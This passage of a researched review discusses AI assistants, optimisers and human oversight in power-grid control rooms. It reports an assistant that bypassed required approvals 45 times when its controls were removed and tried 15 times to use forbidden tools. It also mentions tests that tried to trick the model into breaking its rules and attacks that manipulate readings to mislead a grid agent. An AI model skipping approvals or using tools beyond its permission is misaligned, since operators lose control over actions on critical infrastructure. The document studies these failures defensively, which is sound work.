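Picault and Goubet (2026), who work at RTE, make this argument in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*. To carry out a study, an analyst there collects data, chooses assumptions, runs a simulation and reads the output, then often starts again with another scenario. Renewable generation creates more scenarios than people can study by hand. RTE's ten-year network plan alone combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption. Experienced staff also have little time to train newcomers, so Picault and Goubet want an assistant that can guide trainees through unfamiliar simulation tools.

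*Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) lists some of the tasks in these studies, such as preparing power-flow cases, choosing which faults to test, extracting results and writing reports. During a disturbance, dispatchers can also receive more alarms than they can read. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025), a presentation from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of an alarm flood.

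The incident Koster observed at TenneT fits this account, since the dispatcher had to search several systems to find the cause of the overload. But many of the listed chores belong to the engineers who prepare studies, and Picault and Goubet do not measure how much of a dispatcher's shift the chores take up. The argument is therefore stronger for planning offices than for control rooms.

### One request, from question to decision

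Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant of this kind for TSO control rooms. A digital twin is a simulation model that receives data from the real grid. In the original three-node grid, where plants at A and B supply the city at C, a request would go as follows:

1. **Question.** The dispatcher types, "What happens at 18:00 if line A–C fails?"
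2. **Choice of tool.** The language model compares the question with a list of nine tools. It picks the line-outage simulation and fills in the line and the hour, in a fixed format that other software can read.
3. **Permission.** A separate program, which the language model cannot bypass, checks that the tool is on the permitted list and the inputs are valid. This simulation also requires approval, so the dispatcher clicks to confirm.
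4. **Power-flow run.** The solver removes A–C from the grid model and calculates the flows. Line B–C, with a limit of 120 MW, now carries 300 MW.
5. **Check.** The program confirms that the solver reached an answer and that the data was complete. If not, the dispatcher gets an error message instead of an estimate.
6. **Summary.** The language model writes the explanation but puts a placeholder wherever a number belongs. The program fills in the numbers from the solver's output and adds a line stating the tool, the grid line and the hour.
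7. **Decision.** The dispatcher checks that the line and hour are right, then asks another question, orders a remedial action or does nothing.

The placeholders are there because language models can make up numbers. *PFAgent* (2026) cites earlier work in which general-purpose models writing code for simple power-flow studies made up technical details and changed the grid data without warning.

However, the language model still writes the text around the numbers, and that text can be fluent but wrong. Suppose the dispatcher asks about the original overload, before any line fails. The solver correctly calculates a flow of 130 MW on line B–C, but the language model generates advice to reduce production at plant A. If the dispatcher then moves 30 MW of production from A to B, the flow on B–C rises to 140 MW, making the overload worse even though every number in the answer was right. A good safeguard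 is to simulate each suggested action before the dispatcher sees it.

### eGridGPT and confidential grid data

That safeguard was already part of eGridGPT, an early design from the same US laboratory, then called NREL. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an 11-step process in which software tests the language model's suggestions on a digital twin. The dispatcher can add complications, such as a communications failure, and the software runs the simulations again. It then removes any option that could cause serious disruption and shows the rest to the dispatcher, who makes the final decision, partly because eGridGPT cannot bear legal responsibility.

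Choi and colleagues tested only a small part of this. Control rooms and planning departments often use different names for the same equipment, and matching them by hand takes staff several weeks. Mistral 7B, a small language model that newer ones have long overtaken, matched the names within minutes. The team then simulated one event with the converted grid model and the control room's own, and got very similar results for the flow on one major route and the frequency at one node.

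This is useful clerical work, but Choi and colleagues don't say how many matches were wrong, and one similar simulation could hide errors elsewhere in the grid. Staff from the system operators in California and Texas gave interviews and reviewed the report, but the report describes no test with dispatchers.

Choi and colleagues deliberately chose a small model. Grid data is confidential, so they allowed only open models that a utility can run on its own computers. Kroposki noted in December 2025 that North American security rules did not permit cloud services for this work. Such a restriction excludes many of the strongest commercial models, which run on their makers' servers. A TSO therefore can't assume that results from those models apply to the ones it is allowed to use.

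Kroposki also presents a follow-up tool for alarms. In the example, several substations stop sending measurements, lines overload and the frequency falls. The tool proposes restarting the data link, rerunning the power flow and redispatching generation, each with a yes-or-no prompt. The tool goes well beyond preparing a study, because a "yes" to redispatch changes the real grid. Yes-or-no prompts also leave more room for automation bias than GridOptions' comparison of options.

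### GridMind and the limits of correct numbers

Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, developed GridMind, which it calls a co-pilot for dispatchers. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) connects language models to two kinds of calculation. One finds the cheapest plant outputs that keep the grid within limits, and the other tests what happens when a single element fails. The study used six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which newer models have since overtaken, and public test grids with up to 300 nodes.

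All six models completed the cost calculation on the 118-node grid. The team then asked each for the five most critical lines. Five models gave the same list, with a worst loading of 137% after a fault. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line and gave a worst loading of 165%. The answers took 25 to 93 seconds.

If the models used the same solver and settings, either GPT-5 Mini reported a wrong figure or the other five missed the worst fault. Jin and colleagues attribute the different answers to how the models were built and trained, and do not determine which answer is correct. The test grid has only 186 lines and transformers, so an ordinary program could simulate the loss of each one and rank the faults by their worst overload. The language model should only explain the resulting list.

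One of the published sample answers has a different problem. It gives total demand as 4,242 MW and total production as 3,868 MW, a gap of about 374 MW. The language model flagged the gap and listed possible causes, which is helpful. One likely cause is that the production total left out a generator, since the answer counts 53 and the paper lists 54 for this grid. But GridMind is supposed to check the power balance before it interprets a result, and the answer still reached the user.

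This matters because *GridMind*, Argonne National Laboratory's public account of the project, quotes Kim as saying that tested tools produce all the numbers and recommendations, and that the system verifies them before users see them. A number can come straight from a solver and still mislead if its label is wrong. Jin and colleagues report no test with dispatchers, so it is unclear whether dispatchers would have noticed the gap without the warning.

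### RTE's link to a working simulator

Public test grids are much smaller and simpler than a TSO's own grid model. In July 2026, Picault and Goubet described pypowsybl-mcp, open-source software that lets a language model run pypowsybl, a simulator that RTE uses internally. It connects the two through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking language models to other programs. Its 34 tools can, for example, load a grid, change it, run a power flow or test the N-1 rule.

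Grid studies pose two problems for this link. Most such connections treat each request separately, but a study changes and tests the same grid many times, so the software has to store the grid's state between requests. An N-1 analysis can also produce more results than a language model can usefully process at once, so the software first filters and groups them, and the model can request the details page by page. Engineers have to choose the filter carefully, because one that is too strict could hide a line loaded just below its limit.

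In the planned workflow, one language model proposes the steps of a study and an expert approves them. Other models then carry out the steps, and the expert approves again before each new phase. Access to tools would depend on a person's job. Trainees would get a restricted set, and control-room staff would not get the tools that planners use to change the structure of the grid.

In preliminary tests, the system completed an N-1 analysis on standard test grids and on full-size RTE grids. These tests are therefore more relevant to a real control room than GridMind's, but the evidence is still limited. Picault and Goubet give no error rate and do not name the language model. Studies with RTE staff are still to come.

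### What the Greek test measured

Mylonas and colleagues provide much more detailed evidence. They tested their assistant on 118 tasks, using a model of the Greek transmission grid with 35 nodes and 46 lines. Some tasks were routine, such as finding peak demand or running a power flow. Others involved missing data, failed services or attempts to trick the language model into breaking its rules.

The main language model was Mistral-Nemo 12B. It completed 93.7% of 590 runs, and chose the right tool and inputs in 96.5% of the routine ones. In a separate comparison, the team removed the controlling program, and then replaced the language model with a simple program that looks for fixed keywords:

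| Result over three rounds of all tasks | Language model with controls | Language model without controls | Keyword program with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool and inputs, routine tasks | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Routine tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
| Answers with fully supported numbers | 100% | 39.2% | 100% |
| Runs that bypassed a required approval | 0 | 45 | 0 |

The controls barely affected whether the language model chose the right tool, but they greatly affected whether the dispatcher would get reliable numbers. The 45 bypassed approvals are less alarming than they sound, because the actions that needed approval started a simulation or a forecast, and none of the nine tools could operate a switch.

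The table understates how well the keyword program did, because the program could run only one tool per request and so failed every task that needed two. It completed 96% of single-step routine tasks, slightly more than the language model's 94% in the main test. The test favoured keywords, because the team generated the questions from templates and dispatchers would phrase theirs less predictably. Still, a TSO that only wants faster access to a few standard studies may not need a language model.

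Mistral-Nemo made 11 errors in choosing tools or inputs over 310 routine runs. Five times it retrieved similar but wrong data, such as solar output instead of wind. Three answers were for the wrong hour, two used the wrong date and one returned the wrong number of records. The numbers were genuine, so the only clue to the error was the label or the line stating the source. Mylonas and colleagues plan to have the software ask a question whenever a request could refer to two easily confused sources.

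Small error rates add up in longer studies. If each tool call is right 96.5% of the time and errors are independent, a study with ten calls has no errors only about 70% of the time. At 99.5% per call, that rises to 95%. The Greek test provides little evidence about long studies because all its multi-step tasks used the same sequence of two tools.

The team also tried three other models, and overall success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%. All four models are small enough to run on a single graphics card and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these error rates do not show the limit of what language models can do. The controls do not depend on the model's ability, and they held in all 1,416 runs across the four models. In the main test, the language model tried 15 times to use a forbidden tool, and the program blocked every attempt.

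A typical answer took about two seconds. The team counted five to eight steps to get the same result from a dashboard, compared with one typed request to the assistant. They did not time people doing either, so the time saved is unknown. No dispatchers took part, and a test script gave the approvals. The team plans a control-room simulation that will measure how quickly people work with the assistant and whether they catch its wrong sources.

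The grid model was also simplified by dividing Greece's total demand equally among 20 points, although real demand is uneven. The test therefore measures how well the assistant handles requests, but provides little evidence of whether the calculated flows match those on the Greek grid.

### Keeping a record of what the assistant did

If an assistant's answer contributes to a bad decision, investigators need to know what data it used. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, but New York regulators also see a risk in utilities' growing dependency on AI and are auditing their use of it (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

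A saved chat is not a sufficient record of a study, because it may omit the tool's inputs and the state of the grid model. Mylonas and colleagues store every tool call with its inputs, result and any approval, as well as the attempts the program blocked. RTE's software can export a study as a Python script, so an engineer can rerun the calculation without the language model. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also calls for logs that reveal tampering and records of which version of the rules was in force.

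These records can show which tool the language model chose, but not reliably why, because the model's written explanation may be plausible but wrong. For most investigations the inputs matter more, because an engineer can check whether the hour, the line and the forecast were right.

### Pilots at system operators

System operators have started by using AI for paperwork. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, set up a pilot of Genie, an assistant from the software company OATI. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written for CAISO by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, explains that staff must check many requests to take lines and power plants out of service for maintenance. A mistake in one request can cause trouble in real-time operation.

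Genie is meant to flag unusual requests and suggest next steps based on procedures and similar past cases. A dispatcher could ask which maintenance requests might limit a major transmission route tomorrow and get an answer that cites the documents. CAISO describes all suggestions as advisory and leaves the final decision to its staff. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI first spent several months learning how more than 200 CAISO staff worked.

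CAISO planned to let users test the tool by the end of 2025 and, according to GovTech, to set its own criteria for success. OATI's *AI for grid operators* now advertises that CAISO staff have cut work from weeks to minutes and quotes a CAISO employee who calls the tool a game-changer. The page gives no measurements, and it comes from the company that sells the product.

PJM, which runs the grid in parts of 13 US states and Washington, DC, uses an AI tool called HyperQ to review applications from new power plants that want to connect. Its checks include whether applicants have proved their right to use the site. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, writes that the tool frees staff for other work. Khan rules out autonomous operation of the grid and considers the dispatcher's discretion more important than ever.

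Neither tool recommends switching or redispatch based on live flows. A dispatcher can check a document search result by opening the document, though the search can still miss a relevant one. Checking advice about flows takes another simulation, and the dispatcher has to know what to simulate. Day-ahead studies are a sensible next use for language models because dispatchers have time to rerun a doubtful result before anyone acts on it.

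## Whether the calculated advice is right for the real grid

Rerunning a study can catch a wrong input, but it can't show whether the program overlooked a better plan or whether the grid model matches the real grid. A more thorough search can help find a better plan, but it doesn't correct the model. It can even make the advice worse, because the more plans a program tries, the more likely it is to find some that look good only because of the model's errors.

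### Plans that no other plan beats

Dispatchers want low line loading and little switching, so there is usually no single best plan. Suppose the busiest line would reach 115% of its limit after the worst fault if the dispatcher left the grid's configuration alone all day. One plan changes the configuration once and brings the loading down to 99%. A second changes it twice and brings the loading down to 80%. A third also changes it twice but only brings the loading down to 90%, so there is no reason to choose it. Between any two of the remaining options, including leaving the configuration alone, one has lower loading and the other needs less switching.

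Engineers call the remaining options the Pareto front. One plan beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The front contains every plan that no other plan beats. Exact multi-objective optimisation finds the whole front and proves that nothing is missing from it.

A common shortcut is to add the goals together with weights, as GridOptions does with many random sets of weights. If w is the penalty for each change, the scores in the example are:

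- no change: 115
- one change: 99 + w
- two changes: 80 + 2w

The one-change plan has a lower score than the no-change plan only if w is below 16, and a lower score than the two-change plan only if w is above 19. No weight meets both conditions, so a search by weights would never return the one-change plan, although it is the simplest one that removes the overload.

### An exact search on TenneT data

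*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* applies exact optimisation to part of the Dutch high-voltage grid on one heavily congested day. The method tries to keep four quantities low:

- the highest line loading after any single fault, at any hour of the day
- the largest number of busbar couplers (the switches that connect two busbars) open at once
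- the number of times the configuration changes
- the number of hours spent outside the default configuration, in which every coupler is closed

Each hour had between about 20,000 and 39,000 permitted configurations. Choosing one for each hour gives around 10¹⁰⁶ possible plans, far too many to list. But a practical plan changes the configuration only a few times, so the algorithm divides the day into blocks of hours during which nothing changes. A 24-hour day contains only 300 possible blocks, and the program can work out the best configuration for each one in advance. It then tries every way of fitting blocks together:

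combinations = (D + 1) × Σ C(23, l) × F(l + 3), summed over l = 0 to L

Here D is the maximum number of open couplers and L the maximum number of changes. C(23, l) is the number of ways to place l changes in the 23 gaps between hours. The Fibonacci number F(l + 3) is the number of ways to choose which blocks use the default configuration, with no two in a row. With up to three open couplers and five changes, there are about 3.3 million combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

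The default configuration would have overloaded lines in nearly every hour, with loading peaking at 144%. The algorithm found the complete Pareto front of 83 trade-offs in under three minutes. One plan kept the highest loading to about 80%, with three couplers open and five changes. Others stayed below 100% with only two couplers open, or with a single change. No plan that stayed below 100% used the default configuration at any point in the day.

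The researchers also tested an evolutionary search, which starts with a varied set of plans, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats. They gave it 30 minutes per run. The best version found nine of the 83 trade-offs, and none of its plans kept the loading below 100%. A TSO that relied on this search might have paid for redispatch that a little switching would have avoided, according to the model.

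This does not show how well GridOptions performs, because GridOptions uses a different search and the researchers did not compare the two. The weighting example shows how GridOptions could miss useful plans, but measuring how often it does would require a direct comparison.

The exact method also has drawbacks. The three minutes exclude the time needed to calculate the flows for every permitted configuration at every hour, a substantial task that has to be repeated when the forecast changes. The method cannot account for the number of busbar operations between one configuration and the next, which TenneT also wants to keep low. The 83 trade-offs correspond to about 164 million different plans. A dispatcher who needs to avoid a particular substation can make use of this variety, but an automatic system would need a rule for choosing among plans with identical scores.

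The method also assumes that the forecast is exact. In the model, a plan that loads the line to 99% of its limit removes the overload just as well as one that loads it to 90%. If forecast errors in the loading follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the first plan has a 42% chance of overloading the line and the second about 2%. A dispatcher may well prefer an extra switching action to such a thin margin. An exact search can find good plans, but somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept.

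### A learned planner on days unlike its training

El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, tried to avoid the long calculation by training agents on TenneT's historical data. The agents could choose among about 100,000 configurations. Once trained, an agent proposes a configuration for each hour of the next day. A second program then finds the best times to switch for each number of changes the dispatcher might allow. The whole process takes four to seven minutes.

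The team counted a day as solved if at least one plan kept every line within its limit after any single fault. It compared two agents with a set of fixed plans, made up of the default configuration and three that experts had designed, from which it took the best for each day:

| Days solved | Training days (50) | Other days from the same period (31) | Later days (181) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained hour by hour | 49 | 31 | 137 |
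| Agent based on AlphaZero | 49 | 31 | 136 |
| Best of the fixed plans | 38 | 24 | 126 |
| Default configuration | 32 | 20 | 84 |

On new days from the same period as the training data, the agents solved every day, while the fixed plans solved 77%. On later days, the agents solved about 76% and the fixed plans 70%. The agents lost most of their advantage in this unseen period, even though they and the test used the same simplified grid model.

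An exact search works through each day from scratch, so it doesn't have this problem. El Manyari and colleagues did not run one, so it is unclear how many of the 44 later days that the better agent failed on could have been solved by switching alone. A dispatcher can reject a weak plan on such a day and order redispatch. An agent working alone would first have to recognise that the day was unfamiliar, and the study did not test whether it could.

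Other teams want to train one agent for each balance between goals. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, found that the best of these agents prevented failures after line outages 30% more successfully than an agent with a single goal. They tested the agents on a grid of only five nodes, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on a national grid.

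### How much better plans are worth

Large savings in a simulation can shrink when measured against what dispatchers already do. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* (Preuschoff, Fester et al., 2024) used real planning data to optimise switching and redispatch together. In the paper's examples, switching reduced the quantity the optimiser minimises by up to 50.7%. The switching that German TSOs had planned already achieved about 70% of that reduction, with much less effort.

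If the quantity is 100 without any switching, existing practice reduces it to about 65 and the optimiser to about 49. The optimiser could therefore improve on existing practice by about 16 points, but this gain was theoretical because its plans changed the grid too often. Requiring each configuration to stay in place for a minimum time made the plans more practical, but they then did worse than the ones people had made.

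A research project with all four German TSOs also developed a more thorough method. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026) reports a test of it on 71 past days, using a model with about 3,000 nodes and 5,000 lines and transformers. With up to five line openings in each hour, the method needed on average about 7% less redispatch than a calculation without switching. This figure covers line openings alone and is not comparable with the 50.7%, which came from selected examples and a different measure. The researchers could not compare their plans fairly with the TSOs' own, because dispatchers may have had newer forecasts and the model left out some operating rules. They conclude that the results do not establish any savings over current practice.

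However, the same work gives a good reason to search by computer. Suppose two parallel lines connect two parts of a grid and both are overloaded. Opening one pushes more power onto the other, so someone who tests one action at a time will reject it. Opening both can send the power along other routes and relieve the congestion. The researchers examined 107 cases on artificial test grids where the best solution used two switching actions. In 28 of them, at least one of the actions raised costs when used alone. In 18, the best single-action solution used neither of the two.

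*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, which describes an optimiser developed at Elia Group, gives an example from a real TSO's grid. No single line opening or substation split gave an acceptable improvement, but combinations of these actions cut the total overload after faults from 1,269 MW to 160 MW. A dispatcher with a simulator could easily give up before finding such a combination.

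Exact methods guarantee the best answer only if they have time to finish. In the tests on artificial grids, the German team gave each search six hours. The exact method found the best known solution more often than a quick approximate method with up to three switching actions, but less often with four or five. Starting the exact search from the quick method's answer worked better than either method alone. This combined search suits day-ahead planning but is too slow for an overload that has already begun.

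### From the simplified calculation to the full one

Most of these searches use the DC calculation, which leaves out reactive power even though it adds to the current that heats a line. A line might have a limit of 100 megavolt-amperes, a unit that counts useful and reactive power together. If the line carries 95 MW, the DC calculation puts it at 95% of its limit. If it also carries 40 megavars of reactive power, the total is √(95² + 40²), or about 103 megavolt-amperes. If the voltage is also 5% below nominal, the current is more than 108% of the limit.

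Errors like this can overturn a ranking. On data from a second TSO, Elia's optimiser evaluated about 512,000 configurations in three minutes with the DC calculation. It then ran a full AC check on the promising ones, including the loss of single elements, and only 16.9% passed. About a quarter failed because overloads got worse or more numerous, although the DC calculation had shown an improvement. In many other cases the AC calculation reached no answer. Poor data or a bad starting guess can cause this, but the researchers suspect that many of these cases are due to voltage collapse, a runaway fall in voltage.

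Dispatchers don't see the rejected candidates, so 16.9% is not the share of the advice they receive that is good. The best plan that passed reduced the total overload from 2,637 MW to 905 MW. But an automatic system that acted on the DC result alone would often make the grid less safe, and the optimiser has time to check only a small selection of its candidates.

The German project had a better result, though for hand-picked plans. The researchers showed dispatchers plans for seven situations. The dispatchers considered all seven plausible at first sight, and all seven later passed the TSOs' AC checks. But the dispatchers warned that some of the actions might not be worth the effort, for example because they would have to coordinate with power plant staff.

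In one example from the project, a good plan came close to a limit. It opened two couplers to divide a substation into three parts. Flows on the two most heavily loaded circuits fell from 132% and 130% of their limits to 107% and 110%, and the calculated cost of redispatch fell by 20.4%. But after one fault, the voltages on the two sides of an open coupler would differ by 14.2 kilovolts. The study's limit was 15, so a model error of less than one kilovolt could hide a violation. Elia's optimiser could not have proposed this plan, because it only considers splits into two parts.

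An AC power flow describes a grid in steady state, so it does not show whether the grid would remain stable in the seconds after a disturbance or whether short-circuit currents would stay within safe limits. Stability and short-circuit calculations take too long for Elia's optimiser, so people do them. Planners in Belgium try to find a switching solution within 30 minutes, and the optimiser takes up to 15, which leaves about 15 minutes to review its proposals and run any extra studies. If the TSO removed the person, it would also have to automate these checks or restrict the software to actions that engineers had already studied.

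### What dispatchers know that models leave out

Some obstacles are not in any power-flow calculation. To find them, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed configurations to dispatchers and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The team, which includes staff from Elia and TenneT, turned the answers into rules for optimisers. The main ones are:

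- keep currents within limits without creating congestion elsewhere
- keep the grid secure after the loss of any single element
- keep voltages stable, and keep voltage levels and angles within safe ranges
- use as few switching actions as possible
- make sure that the equipment can physically carry out the change
- coordinate with neighbouring grids

This method is sensible because people often can't list all their rules in advance but can explain what is wrong with a particular plan. But it only uncovers rules that the plans shown to them break, so a new search method or a new pattern of flows may require another round of questions.

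Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, list 14 constraints and mark those that an optimiser can include directly. Only four qualify: current and voltage limits on the TSO's own grid, the same limits on neighbouring and lower-voltage grids, keeping the grid connected, and planned outages of equipment. The rest are harder to include:

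| Kind of constraint | What the optimiser cannot directly include |
|---|---|
| Physics | Short-circuit currents, stability |
| Equipment | Wear on equipment, service life of switches |
| Work | Effort to check an action, effort to carry it out, available staff |
| Timing | Order of switching, fit with switching planned for later |
| Emergencies | Requirements for restoring the grid after a blackout |

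Some of these are preferences rather than fixed limits, and congestion software lacks the data for others. Optimisers will be able to include more of them over time. The German project's model, for instance, already limits how often the configuration may change. But an algorithm can allow for a shortage of substation staff only if someone enters the staff rota.

A plan that is safe once complete may have to be rejected because the grid would be unsafe partway through the switching. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that TSOs often leave the best configurations unused or apply only part of them, and argues that optimisers should also plan the intermediate steps. For example, opening both of the two parallel lines relieves the congestion, but after the first one opens, the second carries more power until it opens too. The dispatcher needs to know whether the second line can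 carry that load until then.

Gardner and colleagues also show how much a person's preferences can improve a plan. Their optimiser's 12-hour plan for a 120-node test grid took 76 switching actions because it kept alternating between two configurations. The researchers doubted that dispatchers would accept this. Using an interface that lets people edit a plan and rerun the optimiser, they found that the two configurations performed almost equally well. They kept one of them for most of the period and changed one substation in another configuration by hand. The edited plan needed 10 actions and scored only 0.2% worse.

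The researchers did the editing themselves, so the experiment does not show that a busy dispatcher would do as well. A penalty for switching would probably have prevented much of the alternation without human editing. However, the final plan included a configuration missing from the optimiser's original list, so a person had added an option as well as a preference.

The agent in Jendrian, Tonkoski and Krybus (2026) also produced a plan that scored well but that dispatchers might not want. Its plan for 25 December reduced the average of the highest line loadings from 109% to 86%, but opened between 12 and 20 couplers. GridOptions, which works on a smaller grid, rejects any configuration that splits more than three substations at once.

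All this favours keeping a person in the process, but doing so limits how often the grid's configuration can change. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* points out that if a transmission system operator wanted to update the configuration every 15 minutes, nobody could choose among thousands of candidates in real time. To make changes that often, dispatchers would have to approve a short list of configurations or a set of rules in advance.

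### Missing, wrong and manipulated measurements

Even a model with the right rules needs correct data about the current state of the grid. In a simulator, unlike on a real grid, an agent normally gets complete, correct readings. AI4REALNET's use case on moving from simulation to real operation addresses this difference. According to Enlit, the assistant has to alert the dispatcher when gaps in the data prevent it from working autonomously. Such alerts would be essential for automatic control, because an agent that keeps acting on bad data is more dangerous than one that stops.

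The project has drawn up 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios for AI in power grids, railways and air traffic, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results. Some tests use perturbation agents, programs that imitate equipment failures and cyberattacks.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, explain how such tests work. Robustness means that an agent keeps performing well when something disturbs its input. Resilience means that it recovers after its performance has dropped. In their tests, the disturbance changes only what the agent sees, while the simulated grid itself stays the same. They measure robustness in several ways:

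- **Lost reward:** the agent's total reward without disturbance minus its total reward with it
- **Survival:** the number of steps before the grid fails
- **Changed decisions:** how often the agent chooses a different action, and how similar that action is to the original one
- **Reward per action:** a low value shows that the agent is acting more often than it needs to
- **Weak points:** for each reading, how often a disturbance to it changes the agent's decision

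To measure resilience, they record how far the reward falls, how long it takes to reach its lowest point, how long it takes to recover, and the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves. They also compare the grid's state with what it would have been without the disturbance.

The team tested one trained agent on the 14-substation grid, in 35 runs of up to four simulated weeks. One perturbation agent made random errors, in which a reading was either off by a random factor or dropped to zero, for half an hour on average. Another changed all the readings slightly, by at most 10%, to make the agent's preferred action look worse. The third learned by trial and error when and where to attack. The results were:

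| Disturbance | Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | Similarity to the original action (0 to 1) | Steps for the grid to return from its largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 20% chance of a new one each step | 6.1 | 0.005 | 331 |
| Random errors, a new one every step | 33.7 | 0.004 | 304 |
| Small changes to all readings | 1.7 | 0.240 | 452 |
| Learned attacks | 53.4 | 0.025 | 1,057 |

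With a 20% chance of a new random error at each step, the agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did without errors, but took more actions to earn the same reward. Ordinary sensor faults may therefore lead to needless switching long before they cause a blackout, and a dispatcher who checks each proposal could prevent some of it. Under the learned attacks, survival time, total reward and reward per action all fell below 30% of their normal values. After such an attack, the grid took more than three and a half simulated days to return to about the state it would have been in without the attack.

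The learned attacks probably exaggerate the danger somewhat, because they could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple plausibility check would catch. Subtle changes are harder to detect. The 10% limit comes from earlier work, which found that state estimation can miss manipulation up to that size. A dispatcher looking at the same manipulated readings may miss it too, so human approval is weak protection here. Independent measurements would help more, starting at the weak points, which on this grid were the line flows and the demand at one substation.

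A changed decision is not necessarily a bad one, since several actions may work equally well. The survival figures are therefore more informative than the number of changes. Tjhay and colleagues don't set thresholds at which an agent could count as safe. They leave that to future work with the people responsible for the grid.

### What a trial alongside live operation would have to show

Tests outside the simulator have begun or are in preparation. Planners at two European TSOs are evaluating Elia's optimiser. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* (Holzhueter, Lytaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with 50Hertz and TenneT that will test learned agents on real grids and aims to build a recommendation tool for control rooms. The next step would be a trial in shadow mode, where nobody carries out the software's decisions.

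Such a trial has to record the software's plan before the dispatcher acts, using the forecast that the dispatcher had at that moment. Otherwise it will have the same problem as the German project, which could not compare its plans with the TSOs' own. Engineers can later test the software's plan and the dispatcher's in a full AC calculation with the measured generation and demand. The calculation also has to cover voltage, stability and short-circuit currents, or the trial will count unusable plans as successes for the software.

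In shadow mode, the real grid follows the dispatcher's decisions, so nobody sees what the software's plan would have done. Only a model can estimate that, and the model may be wrong. But engineers can measure the model's errors by having the software predict the new flows and voltages each time a dispatcher switches something, then comparing the predictions with the meter readings. If the predictions are often wrong by 5% of a line's limit, a plan with a 1% margin can't be relied on to keep the line within that limit.

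When dispatchers reject a plan, they should say why, as they did for Westerbeck and colleagues. If they keep giving reasons that no rule in the software covers, the software isn't ready to act alone. The trial should also include construction periods, failed sensors and unusual power flows, and show that the software alerts dispatchers that it needs help before it proposes something harmful.

The number of tests needed depends on what the software will be allowed to do. If it makes no harmful decision in n independent tests, its true failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. In the earlier cost example, automatic control was worthwhile if it failed less than about 6% of the time, and 50 tests without a failure would be enough to show that. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 such tests. An advisory tool needs less evidence of this kind if dispatchers catch its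 mistakes.

An agent that decides every five minutes makes more than 100,000 decisions a year, but most are decisions to do nothing on a quiet grid, and consecutive decisions are far from independent. A year of live operation may include only a handful of serious faults. Engineers will have to simulate most of the dangerous cases, so checking the model against meter readings is the most important part of the trial.

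## Whether dispatchers notice and correct bad advice

Much of the case for advisory software depends on dispatchers catching its mistakes. Their review takes time and makes the grid safer only if they reject bad plans and accept good ones. Researchers have measured how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice in simulated process plants, cockpits and air traffic control, but have hardly studied these errors in grid control rooms.

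### How human checking fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Suppose a tool proposes opening line A–B in the three-node grid, which would leave the plant at A connected only through line A–C. The maintenance schedule shows that a crew will take A–C out of service at 14:00, but the tool's model does not include this outage. If the dispatcher approves the plan without looking at the schedule, the plant will lose its connection when the crew starts work.

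People can also overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it. *Automation*, which compared people's responses to the same events with and without a decision aid, found that the aid caused these omissions, rather than general carelessness. The aid modestly improved performance on the other events. Dispatchers could similarly miss an overload that is absent from a hypervision task list.

Dispatchers can also make the opposite error and distrust good advice. For example, the advice may be to open two overloaded parallel lines. A dispatcher who tests this plan one step at a time may reject it, even though the two actions together would work. The TSO then pays for redispatch it did not need.

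Loss of skill takes longer to appear. When a tool breaks down, a dispatcher who has spent three years choosing from its shortlist has less experience of finding switching actions without it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. People therefore get the hardest cases with the least practice. They also have to watch for rare faults in a system that nearly always works, which people do badly. For example, an agent might clear every ordinary overload for a year and then fail during a storm with two lines out. The dispatcher would have to take over a grid in an unfamiliar configuration that the agent had chosen. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*,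 call this the "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which people who have stopped following events do not know what or where the problem is when they have to step in.

### The GridOptions user study

GridOptions, TenneT's tool, has had the best-documented user test of any congestion software in a control room. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested all eight senior dispatchers who used it, one at a time, in the control room (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025).

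In the first round, each dispatcher filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Four completed every task without help. Two needed help only with the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often, but nobody failed a task.

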